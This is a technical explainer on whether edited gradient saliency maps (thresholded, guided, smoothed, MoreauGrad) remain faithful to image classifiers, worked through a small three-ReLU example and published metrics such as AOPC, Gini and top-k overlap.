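# Edited gradient saliency maps: do sparsified, guided and smoothed maps still show what a model computes?

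## Gradient saliency maps, and what it means for one to be faithful

A gradient saliency map gives every input feature of a neural network a score for how strongly a small change in that feature would change the network's output. In an image classifier the features are pixel values, so the scores form an image, usually a heatmap in which the brightest points mark the highest-scoring pixels. Engineers use these maps to find out what a classifier responds to. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, the kind of fault a good map should reveal.

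Computing a gradient saliency map takes a single backward pass through a trained network and requires no change to the model. The map is hard to read, though, because on photographs the scores tend to scatter across the image like noise. Researchers have tried to clean it up by setting small scores to zero, changing the rules of the backward pass, averaging the map over noisy copies of the image, or filtering out fine detail. An edited map is the result of any such change to the gradient, or to how it is computed, that leaves the trained model as it is. Editing usually makes a map look better, but we need exact definitions to determine whether the edited map still describes the same network.

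### The gradient of a class score

A classifier computes one number for each class, the logit, and softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, defined a pixel's saliency using the logit. They first considered a logit that is linear in the image, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of the matching pixel. A deep network's logit is far from linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near any one image by a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂x at that image. The pixels with the largest derivatives are those that have to change least to affect the logit most.

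Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, so they used the maps to locate objects in photographs for a 2013 contest. They passed the maps to a standard segmentation routine and drew a box around the result. Although the network had learned only from image labels, the method reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training had included object locations. So the gradient carries information about where an object is, but this result doesn't show which pixels the classifier relies on.

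The raw gradient is the unedited vector of partial derivatives of one output with respect to every input feature, signs included. The choice of output matters because the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used logits rather than probabilities to generate images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) instead differentiate the softmax output in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*.

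### A network small enough to work by hand

Most of the networks in this literature contain ReLUs, units that pass a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Here is a network with three inputs and three ReLUs:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − 3·ReLU(x2 − x3) + 4·ReLU(x1 − 2)

At the input x = (1, 1, 0), the ReLUs receive 2, 1 and −1. The first two output their inputs unchanged and the third outputs zero, so f = 2·2 − 3·1 + 4·0 = 1.

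Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, runs through the same network from the output to the input. It starts with a signal of 1 at the output and multiplies by the output weights, so the signals 2, −3 and 4 arrive at the three ReLUs. Each ReLU then applies a simple rule: it lets the signal through if its own input was positive on the forward pass, and blocks it otherwise. The third ReLU was off, so its signal of 4 stops there. The remaining signals, 2 and −3, travel back along the first layer's weights:

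- x1 feeds only the first active ReLU, with weight 1, and receives 2.
- x2 feeds both active ReLUs, with weight 1 each, and receives 2 − 3 = −1.
- x3 feeds the second ReLU with weight −1 and receives (−3)·(−1) = 3.

The raw gradient of f is therefore (2, −1, 3). The same kind of steps apply in a convolutional network. The backward pass sends the signal through flipped copies of the filters. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so the backward pass returns the signal to the position that held that value.

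Suppose the same hidden units also serve a second class, with logit

g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2 − x3)

whose value at x is also 1 and whose raw gradient is (1, 0, 1). With two classes the effect of softmax becomes visible. The two logits tie, so each class has probability 0.5, and the gradient of the first class's probability is 0.5·0.5 times the difference between the two raw gradients, which comes to (0.25, −0.25, 0.5). For the logit f, x1 matters twice as much as x2. For the probability they matter equally, in opposite directions. Neither map is wrong, but they describe different outputs, and a comparison between a logit map from one paper and a probability map from another would mix the two.

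### Exact inside a region, abrupt at its edge

For a ReLU network, the Taylor approximation is exact as long as no ReLU switches on or off, because the network then only adds and multiplies by fixed weights. In the example, the pattern "on, on, off" holds wherever x1 + x2 > 0, x2 > x3 and x1 < 2, and there f(x) = 2·x1 − x2 + 3·x3 exactly. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) states the general result that such a network divides the input space into finitely many polytopes (flat-sided cells) and is affine (linear plus a constant) on each. The gradient is therefore constant within a cell, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) proves from the fact that the signs of the internal activations determine the gradient. The outputs for different classes share the same cells, and *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*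 (2020) describes the network in each cell by a single matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. For the example, that matrix has the rows (2, −1, 3) and (1, 0, 1).

The output is continuous at the edge of a cell, but the gradient can jump. Moving x1 from 1 to just past 2 switches on the third ReLU and changes the gradient of f from (2, −1, 3) to (6, −1, 3). Moving x3 just past 1 instead switches off the second ReLU and changes the gradient to (2, 2, 0), so x3, which had the largest score, now has a score of zero, and the score of x2 has changed sign. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that two cells that differ by one neuron have different slopes for all but a vanishingly small set of weights, so jumps like these are normal. The gradient has no single value exactly on an edge, but this hardly matters in practice because edges have no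 volume and an input almost never lands on one.

### Why the maps look grainy

A network with three inputs and three ReLUs has only a handful of cells, but a photograph classifier has a vast number, some of them very small. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image by a random step too small for a person to see and recorded the partial derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the way. The classifier gave the right label throughout, yet the derivatives swung by amounts that were large even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient. Ordinary training does not push derivatives to vary smoothly, so one pixel's score can differ sharply from its neighbour's, which makes the map look grainy.

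This explains how the grain arises, but not whether it means anything. The grain may show that the network really depends on scattered pixels, or it may be a by-product of measuring slopes at a single point. Smilkov and colleagues allowed for both possibilities in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called the matter uncertain. If the grain does reflect the network's dependence on those pixels, cleaning up the map removes information about the model.

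### Ordinary display is already editing

Published figures rarely show the raw gradient. A colour pixel has three partial derivatives, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest. They also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so even these 2013 maps were slightly smoothed. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used either the largest absolute value or the Euclidean length of the three derivatives, and pointed out that both lose the direction of the effect. If a pixel's red, green and blue derivatives were (2, −1, 3), the first rule would give 3 and the second √14, about 3.74, and neither number would show that more green lowers the score.

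Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues found that for white handwritten digits on black, a positive gradient consistently means that a brighter pixel there supports the class. For varied photographs, they got clearer maps from absolute values. They suggest this is because a ball gives negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background.

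The same paper recommends clipping. A few pixels have gradients far above the rest, and if the colour scale stretches to fit them, the map can come out almost entirely black. The usual remedy is to cap the scores at the 99th percentile, which keeps the order of the other pixels but erases all differences among the top one percent.

Some methods also multiply each score by the pixel's own value. In the example this gives the map (2·1, −1·1, 3·0) = (2, −1, 0). The third feature had the largest gradient but gets a score of zero because its value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues warn that if black is coded as 0, such a map will never mark a black ball on a white background. They add that the extra sharpness of these maps may come from edges in the photograph rather than from the network. In a linear model, though, the product of weight and value is exactly what a feature adds to the score, so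 the multiplication does have a meaning, but a different one from the gradient's.

### Two standards

An edited map can be accurate in two senses. Fidelity to the gradient is how close the map is to the raw gradient of the same model at the same input. Faithfulness to the model is how well the map identifies the features that the model's output depends on.

Fidelity is how closely two lists of numbers match, which we can calculate once we choose a distance measure. To judge faithfulness, we have to compare a map's scores with how the function behaves. That takes experiments, and we must first decide what "depends on" should mean. Wang and colleagues point out that a map has one unknown score per feature but only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many maps fit, and importance has no rigorous definition that would pick one out.

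The raw gradient has perfect fidelity by definition, but it may not be faithful, because a slope at one point can miss a dependence that appears a little further away. In the example, the gradient predicts that raising x1 from 1 to 3 will raise f from 1 to 5. The true value is 9, because the third ReLU switches on along the way and does not contribute to the gradient at x. The gradient can also miss a dependence where the function has flattened out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at 1. An edit that moves a map away from the gradient might therefore bring it closer to what the model uses or further from it, and the map's distance from the gradient does not show which.

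Papers do not use consistent terms for these standards. Gong and colleagues write of "fidelity" to the simple gradient map, their name for the unedited gradient, but they test faithfulness by removing pixels and measuring how much the output falls. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) use "faithfulness" for a kind of fidelity to the gradient. They treat an edited map as the gradient of a surrogate, a smoother function standing in for the network, and use the term for the gap in fine detail between the surrogate's map and the original's. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness. Readers therefore have to check what a paper measured to know which standard its results concern.

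### Measuring closeness and concentration

The simplest measure of fidelity is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two maps' scores. Doubling every score in the map (2, −1, 3) leaves the heatmap looking the same but gives a distance of 3.74 from the original. Because the distance depends on scale, researchers often rescale maps to a common range first. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) scales its maps to run from −1 to 1.

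Rank correlation ignores scale and compares only the order of the features. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6·Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's ranks in the two maps. It equals 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The result can depend on whether the maps' signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's top layers with random weights and compared the new maps with the originals. For integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image, the rank correlation stayed high when they took absolute values first but fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

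Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that two maps have in common. Gong and colleagues set k at 40% of the pixels with non-zero scores and compute the overlap as a Dice score, which equals this share when k features are taken from each map.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two maps as images by sliding a small window over both and comparing the average brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Identical maps score 1. Large blank areas inflate the score. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting points and found that one method for making maps sparse gave a high SSIM between the two networks' maps. However, the maps matched mainly where both were blank, and the top-k overlap showed that the highlighted regions differed.

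The Gini index involves no comparison at all. It measures how far a map concentrates its scores in a few features. Sort the absolute scores from smallest, a(1), to largest, a(n), and divide each by their sum A. Then

Gini = 1 − 2·Σ (a(k)/A)·((n − k + ½)/n), summed over k = 1 to n

A map with equal scores everywhere has an index of 0, and a map with a single non-zero score has an index of 1 − 1/n, which is close to 1 for an image. Gong and colleagues report an index of 46.5% for an ordinarily trained classifier on a ten-class set of photographs. A map with a high index looks tidy but can still mark the wrong pixels.

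### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

The most common test of faithfulness removes features in the order the map ranks them and records what happens to the output. If the map has found the features that matter, the output should drop quickly. Samek and colleagues gave this deletion test its standard form. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, replaced the highest-ranked square with random values, then the next, and continued for 100 squares, about 16% of the image. Write x(0) for the intact image and x(k) for the image after k removals. The area over the perturbation curve, AOPC, is the average fall in output:

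AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))] ⟩, summed over k = 0 to L

where L is the number of removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the data set. A larger AOPC means a steeper fall and, on this test, a more faithful map. The result depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and a damaged image may upset a network for reasons that have nothing to do with the map.

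Deletion is one of many criteria for faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues examine eight, including AOPC, and show that such criteria can rank the same two maps in opposite orders. Another of these criteria, explanation infidelity, measures how well a map predicts changes in the model's output. It perturbs the input at random, multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's score, and adds up the products to get the predicted change in output. Infidelity is the average squared error between the predicted and actual changes, so lower is better.

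The example network shows a reversal. The table compares the raw gradient of f with its absolute value and with the gradient multiplied by the input. Features are ranked by signed score, deletion sets a feature to 0, and the infidelity calculation changes each feature independently by +0.1 or −0.1.

| Map | Scores for x1, x2, x3 | L2 distance from raw gradient | Rank correlation with it | Top-1 overlap with it | Gini index | AOPC | Infidelity |
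|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 2, −1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Gradient times input | 2, −1, 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 0.09 |

The raw gradient has a perfect infidelity score and the product with the input has the worst of the three, but the product clearly wins on AOPC because of the order in which inputs are deleted. The raw gradient puts x3 first, and deleting it changes nothing because it is already 0. Deleting x1 then takes f from 1 to −1, and deleting x2 brings it to 0. The total falls from the original value after zero, one, two and three deletions are therefore 0, 0, 2 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The product puts x1 first, so the fall of 2 comes one step earlier and the average is higher.

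Infidelity with small nudges measures slope. Inside a single linear region, with independent nudges of equal size, it equals a constant (here 0.01) times the squared L2 distance between the map and the raw gradient, so this test of faithfulness becomes a test of fidelity to the raw gradient. Deletion measures slope multiplied by how far the feature moves to reach its replacement value. For a replacement of 0, this is the gradient times the input.

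## Making a map sparse: thresholds and penalties

Sparsification sets the smaller entries of a map to zero, so only a few features stay marked. In a map of a photograph, this removes most of the grain, whether or not the grain is meaningful. The simplest versions apply a cut-off to the finished gradient. Sparsified SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad combine a cut-off with smoothing, which makes them harder to compare with the raw gradient.

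### Cutting off the small entries

Hard top-k thresholding keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the example's raw gradient (2, −1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3). This map keeps 9/14, or about 64%, of the gradient's squared length (4 + 1 + 9 = 14), and its L2 distance from the gradient is √5, or about 2.24. With k = 2, the map is (2, 0, 3) and the distance is 1. No other map with k non-zero entries is closer to the raw gradient, because the squared distance is the sum of the squares of the dropped entries, and thresholding drops the entries with the smallest squares.

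Soft thresholding moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount α and stops at zero. With α = 1 the example becomes (1, 0, 2). This marks the same two features as (2, 0, 3) but lies further from the raw gradient, at √3 or 1.73, and it exaggerates the contrast: x3 had one and a half times the score of x1 and now has twice the score. In return, the map changes gradually. An entry that weakens fades to zero, whereas under hard thresholding it vanishes from its full value the moment another entry overtakes it. Soft thresholding also solves a neat optimisation problem. For a raw gradient G, it gives the map v that minimises

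½·‖v − G‖² + α·Σ|v(i)|

The first term keeps the map close to the gradient. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the entries' absolute values and pushes small entries to exactly zero.

Thresholding a single gradient cannot make it steadier. When x1 passes 2 in the example network, only the first entry of the raw gradient changes, from 2 to 6, but the top-1 map switches from the third feature, (0, 0, 3), to the first, (6, 0, 0).

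### Sparsified SmoothGrad

Because of that instability, an attacker can greatly alter the saliency map without changing the predicted class, using a change to the image too small to see. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, looked for a map with a provable limit on how much such an attack can alter it. They found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input, gave no useful guarantee. Before averaging, their sparsified version takes the absolute values of each copy's gradient and sets the top fraction τ to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's final score is therefore the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in that top fraction.

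Suppose we make four noisy copies of the example input, and the noise pushes x1 above 2 in one of them. The raw gradients are (2, −1, 3) for three copies and (6, −1, 3) for the fourth. Plain averaging gives (3, −1, 3), so x1 and x3 tie. If we keep only the largest entry per copy, the sparsified average is (0.25, 0, 0.75), and x3 scores higher because each kept entry counts as 1, whether the slope is 3 or 6. If we keep two entries per copy, they are always x1 and x3, so the map is (1, 0, 1) and the two tie again.

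The guarantee concerns top-K overlap: how many of the K highest-scored pixels stay in the top K after an attack. Write d for the L2 size of the attack, σ for the standard deviation of the noise, Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and h[i] for the i-th largest score in the map. At least i of the top K pixels are sure to stay if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h[i]) − 2d/σ) ≥ h[2K − i]

The condition rests on a limit to how fast a noise-averaged score between 0 and 1 can change. After Φ⁻¹ is applied to the scores, an attack of size d can lower one pixel's score by at most d/σ and raise another's by at most d/σ, so a lead of 2d/σ cannot be overtaken. With σ = 0.2 and d = 0.03, for example, a pixel selected in 75% of the copies is certain to stay ahead of any pixel selected in fewer than about 64%. The rank 2K − i comes from counting. If fewer than i of the original top K stayed, at least K − i + 1 outsiders would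 replace the others, and at least one of them must have originally ranked below 2K − i. But the condition keeps the first i pixels ahead of that outsider, so if it enters the top K, all i of them are there too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than i stayed.

In practice we can only average a limited number of copies, so the bound must allow for sampling error. With the 50 copies usual for SmoothGrad, a standard ImageNet photograph (150,528 colour values) would need a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the bound could certify anything. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error per score from 0.395 to 0.031. Even then, the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad, with its scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were almost useless.

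Capping the largest entries, rather than zeroing the small ones, turns out to fix this. Levine and colleagues also tried a relaxed version that keeps graded values between 0 and 1. When it only set small entries to zero, the certificates stayed nearly vacuous. When it also capped the top 1% of entries at 1, they were almost as good as for the fully binary map. This is probably because, without the cap, a few extreme gradients set the scale, leaving the other scores so close together near zero that no pixel is safely ahead of the rest.

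A certificate of this kind guarantees only stability, so a map that marked the same pixels on every image would pass perfectly. It also gives one number for the whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) object that a few unstable pixels can lower such a score, and in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* they replace it with a guarantee for each pixel. Their method works with any attribution map, and the first step is again to set the top K% of pixels to 1 and the rest to 0.

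### MoreauGrad

Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, smooth the function by optimisation instead of random noise. The Moreau envelope of a function f replaces its value at x with the lowest value it can reach nearby, plus a charge for the distance travelled:

f^ρ(x) = min over z of [ f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2ρ) ]

A larger ρ penalises distance from x less and smooths more. If z* is the minimising point, the gradient of the envelope is (x − z*)/ρ, a standard formula derived in the University of Michigan's *Smoothing proofs*. Wherever f is differentiable at z*, this is also the gradient of f at z*, so MoreauGrad is the raw gradient of the same model at a nearby input with a lower score. The envelope is therefore a surrogate of the kind that Mehrpanah and colleagues describe.

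With ρ = 0.1 in the example network, the minimum for x = (1, 1, 0) lies at z* = (0.8, 1.1, −0.3). This is in the same linear region as x, so MoreauGrad returns the raw gradient, (2, −1, 3). At x = (2.1, 1, 0) the raw gradient is (6, −1, 3), but the minimum has x1 = 1.9, which is back across the edge at x1 = 2, so MoreauGrad still returns (2, −1, 3). As x1 increases from 2.2 to 2.6, MoreauGrad's first entry rises linearly from 2 to 6. The envelope therefore replaces the raw gradient's jump at the edge with a gradual change, but its first entry is too low between x1 = 2 and x1 = 2.6.

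Zhang and Farnia prove a limit on how steep such a ramp can be. If the input moves by a distance d, the map moves by at most d/min(ρ, 1/λ − ρ), where λ measures how sharply f curves downwards and ρ must be smaller than 1/λ. A ReLU network generally has no such λ. In the example, the term −3·ReLU(x2 − x3) has a downward corner at x2 = x3 that is too sharp for any finite λ. Zhang and Farnia avoid this problem by averaging f over random noise before taking the envelope. For their smaller image sets, they also trained networks with softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU.

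Adding an L1 term, η·Σ|z(i) − x(i)|, to the penalty for moving from x to z makes the map sparse. A coordinate now moves only if its slope exceeds η, and the map is the scaled displacement (z* − x)/ρ. The conditions for a minimum imply that this equals the raw gradient at z*, soft-thresholded at η, with every sign reversed. For the example at (1, 1, 0) with η = 1, the map is (−1, 0, −2). A heatmap of absolute values hides the reversal, but someone reading the signed scores would mistake support for a class for evidence against it.

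The group version penalizes whole blocks of adjacent pixels. It sets a block to zero if the block's Euclidean length is at or below the threshold, and otherwise shrinks all its entries by the same proportion. This favours connected patches, but whether a feature stays in the map then depends on its block as well as its own slope. Suppose we put x2 and x3 in one block and x1 in another. Thresholding the raw gradient at 2 then gives (0, −0.37, 1.10). The feature x1 disappears even though its slope is twice as steep as that of x2, because x2 shares a block with x3.

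| Method | Values of the marked features | Order among them | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard top-k | Unchanged | Kept | Kept |
| Soft thresholding | Each reduced by α | Kept | Kept |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | Replaced by selection frequencies | Can change or collapse into ties | Lost |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | Soft-thresholded slopes at z* | Can change if z* lies in another region | All reversed |
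| Group-sparse MoreauGrad | Slopes at z*, shrunk block by block | Kept within a block, can change between blocks | All reversed |

Zhang and Farnia also measured how faithful each edited map is to the raw gradient, using the average L2 distance between them. The distance grew steadily with ρ, and the SmoothGrad methods reached similar values as their noise increased. The distance for integrated gradients was 0.34 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 0.40 on ImageNet. By this measure, the sparse maps are no further from the raw gradient than maps people already use. Zhang and Farnia suggest that this distance may explain why all these maps look better and are more stable.

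### What sparse maps are good for

The usual argument for sparse gradient maps is that they are easier for people to interpret, which Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) take as established in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Zhang and Farnia add a reason to expect an accurate map to be sparse in some tasks, which is that a fairly small group of pixels may be enough to identify what a picture shows.

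Zhang and Farnia illustrate the benefit with two mistakes by an ImageNet classifier. It labelled a picture of a gas pump "tricycle", and the sparse map highlighted a person between two wheels. It labelled a church "restaurant", and the map highlighted people sitting on benches. An engineer could act on these hints and might well miss them in a dense map. But both explanations are plausible interpretations made after the fact, and Zhang and Farnia did not remove the person or the benches to see whether the label changed.

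Sparsity deserves less credit than it usually gets for robustness to small input changes, the other main argument for sparse maps. Zhang and Farnia prove the same limit for Sparse MoreauGrad as for the dense version, so the guarantee comes from the envelope. Levine and colleagues attacked maps of CIFAR-10 images and found their relaxed sparse map considerably steadier than SmoothGrad, but only about as steady as a dense variant that averages squared gradients. In similar attacks on three image sets, MoreauGrad and its sparse version beat the other methods on L2 distance, top-k overlap and SSIM. SSIM is inflated for any map with large blank areas, so top-k overlap is the more informative score. The L1 penalty does produce a sparse map that keeps the proven limit, which hard thresholding of a single gradient cannot do.

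### What the deletion test found

Gong and colleagues argue that this kind of sparsity reduces fidelity. They open with a picture of one raw gradient map and its sparsified version, whose fidelity score is more than 82% lower. In a larger comparison on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they measure the loss of fidelity by how far each sparse map's AOPC falls below that of a denser base map.

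| Sparse map | Base map | Loss at 20 steps | Loss at 50 steps | Loss at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparsification | Raw gradient | 2.75% | 18.93% | 36.16% |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad | 25.34% | 24.84% | 18.13% |
| Sparse MoreauGrad | SmoothGrad | 11.29% | 32.32% | 45.61% |

The single picture is an extreme case, since its loss is more than twice the table's largest figure for plain sparsification. The rows also measure different things. Gong and colleagues compared the last two methods with SmoothGrad to separate the effect of sparsity from that of smoothing. This works for Sparsified SmoothGrad, but the dense counterpart of Sparse MoreauGrad is ordinary MoreauGrad, so the last row mixes the effect of sparsity with the difference between two kinds of smoothing.

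A bigger problem is that AOPC, which Gong and colleagues call fidelity, measures faithfulness to the model, not to the raw gradient. An edited map could differ greatly from the gradient and still have a higher AOPC, as the gradient times the input did in the three-feature example. Thresholding lowers fidelity to the gradient, as measured by L2 distance, but the table doesn't measure that loss. For hard thresholding, we can calculate it exactly from the dropped entries without running the model.

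### Tied zeros

Deletion tests use only the order of the pixels, and hard and soft thresholding both preserve the order of the pixels they leave nonzero. If the test ranks pixels by absolute value and removes them one at a time, a thresholded map and its raw gradient delete the same pixels until the nonzero ones run out, so thresholding loses nothing on the test up to that point. After that, every remaining pixel in the thresholded map has a score of zero and the test must delete them in an arbitrary order, while the raw gradient still ranks them.

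In the example, the AOPC depends heavily on how ties are broken. For the top-1 map (0, 0, 3), the test deletes x3 first, which leaves f unchanged, and x1 and x2 are then tied. If x1 is deleted next, the falls in f after zero to three deletions are 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the AOPC is 0.75, the same as for the raw gradient. If x2 is deleted next, f rises from 1 to 2, the falls are 0, 0, −1 and 1, and the AOPC is 0. The map therefore loses either none or all of the raw gradient's AOPC, and breaking the tie at random gives an average loss of 50%.

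Ties could plausibly account for most or even all of the loss that the table shows for plain sparsification. There is almost no loss at 20 steps, then more and more, which is the pattern ties would produce. Suppose that deleting pixels in the raw gradient's order lowers the output at a constant rate, that the marked pixels run out after m of L steps, and that deleting tied pixels lowers the output at a fraction r of the original rate. The relative loss is then roughly (1 − r)·(1 − m/L)². With m = 15 and r = 0.55, this comes to about 3, 22 and 33% at 20, 50 and 100 steps, compared with the measured 2.75, 18.93 and 36.16%. The fit is weak evidence because I chose two parameters to match three measurements. Gong and colleagues do not report how many pixels they kept, how much of the image each step removed or how they broke ties, so this explanation is an inference.

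Thresholding may also cause a loss by changing the order in which the test removes pixels. In the standard form of the test by Samek and colleagues, each step removes a square of pixels, and the order depends on each square's total score. A square with many middling scores may lose all of them to the threshold and fall behind a square with one high score, so the order can change from the first step. Either way, the loss means that the small entries carried useful information about the model's response, not that the marked pixels were the wrong ones.

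Zeros cannot explain the row for Sparsified SmoothGrad so easily, because its loss is already 25.34% at 20 steps and shrinks later. The early steps should draw on pixels with high selection frequencies, not on the zeros. The problem is probably at the top of the ranking. This method discards the size of each gradient and counts only how often a pixel was selected, which reorders the strongest pixels and creates ties among them. Ties are unavoidable in the binary version, although Levine and colleagues remark that ties in smoothed scores are very unlikely in practice. With 8,192 copies, a score can take only 8,193 values, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 entries. With 64 copies, the number Gong and colleagues used in their robustness tests, there are only 65 possible values.

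Sparse MoreauGrad shows both patterns, with a noticeable loss at 20 steps and a steep rise afterwards. Ties among zeros may well cause the rise. The early loss could come from the mismatched base map or from slopes measured at a shifted input.

Three changes to the test would separate these causes. Stopping when the marked pixels run out would show whether a sparse map had marked the right ones. Averaging over many random orders of the tied pixels would show how much of a score was luck. Breaking ties by the raw gradient's order would remove the effect of the zeros. For plain thresholding with single-pixel deletions, the loss would then be exactly zero.

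## Guided backpropagation and other changes to the backward pass

Thresholding edits a gradient after the backward pass has finished. Other methods edit the signal during the backward pass, at every ReLU, so a small change to the rule used there compounds across all the layers. Guided backpropagation, the best known of these methods, gives crisp outlines of the object in a photograph, whereas the raw gradient gives a scatter of dots.

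### Four rules for one ReLU

On the forward pass, a ReLU has input z and output a. On the backward pass, it receives a signal R from the layer above, and a rule determines what passes to the layer below. In the table, 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The last three columns show each rule applied to the example network at x = (1, 1, 0), where the three ReLUs of f receive the signals 2, −3 and 4.

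| Method | Signal passed down | Signals passed for f | Map for f | Map for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1[z > 0]·R | 2, −3, 0 | (2, −1, 3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| DeconvNet | 1[R > 0]·R | 2, 0, 4 | (6, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1[z > 0]·1[R > 0]·R | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| RectGrad, with τ = 0 | 1[a·R > τ]·R | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed DeconvNet to show which pattern in an image had activated a chosen unit deep inside a network. It runs the network's operations in reverse, returning each pooled value to the position it came from, setting negative values to zero and applying flipped copies of the filters. They set negative values to zero because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction shouldn't be either. That reason is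 sensible for reconstructing activations, but it has nothing to do with how sensitive a class score is to a pixel. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that the other two steps match ordinary backpropagation, so DeconvNet differs from it only in the ReLU rule.

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), after building a network without pooling layers. DeconvNet relies on the recorded positions of the pooled values and failed completely without them. The guided rule, which depends on the signs of both z and R, worked equally well with and without those positions.

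*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) generalises the guided rule in a method called RectGrad. The product a·R estimates how much a unit contributes to the output, and RectGrad passes a signal back only if this product exceeds a threshold τ. Each layer has its own τ, set at a percentile of its products, usually the 98th. At the input, RectGrad multiplies each score by the pixel's value and drops negative results, which changes nothing in the example. With τ = 0, RectGrad equals guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. The map stays close to this for percentiles from 20 to 80, because most units are off and their products are zero. It thins out only above the 80th percentile.

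RectGrad moves sparsification inside the network. Kim and colleagues argue that small background signals grow through repeated multiplication as the gradient travels back to the input, so a threshold on the finished map can't separate them from the rest. To show that the graininess of a raw gradient can be meaningless, they put a random patch in the corner of every training image and found that the trained network's gradient still marked it. But this shows only that the patch is useless for the task. A network that applies the same filters across the whole image may well respond to the patch anyway, in which case the gradient there accurately reflects what the network computes.

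### What the altered rules compute

By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a ReLU's input is R, the derivative with respect to the ReLU's output, times the ReLU's slope. This holds whatever the sign of R. A backward rule that depends on the sign of R multiplies R by a factor that isn't the slope of anything in the network, so the result at the input is no longer the derivative of the output.

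In the example, the second ReLU lowers f, and the guided rule drops the signal of −3 that reaches it. That signal made the score of x2 negative and was the only source of x3's score, because raising x3 weakens this unit. Without it, the map is (2, 2, 0), so x2 changes sign and x3, the feature with the largest gradient, scores zero.

Both changes misrepresent the model as well as differ from the gradient. Raising x3 from 0 to 0.5 raises f from 1 to 2.5, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 lowers f from 1 to 0.9. The L2 distance between the guided map and the raw gradient is 4.24. The gradient's length is 3.74, so an all-zero map would be closer to it than the guided map is.

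The guided map for the second class, g, is (1, 1, 0). After scaling, it is identical to the map for f, although the raw gradients differ. Both classes get their positive evidence from the ReLU on x1 + x2. Among the active units, the classes differ only in how heavily the second ReLU counts against each class relative to that positive evidence, and the guided rule removes this difference.

We can recover the lost part by also computing the guided map for the negative of the score, −f. That map is (0, 3, −3), and subtracting it from the guided map for f gives the raw gradient, (2, 2, 0) − (0, 3, −3) = (2, −1, 3). This works for any network with one hidden layer, because every number equals its positive part minus the positive part of its negative. The guided map of such a network is also the exact gradient of the same network with its negative output weights deleted.

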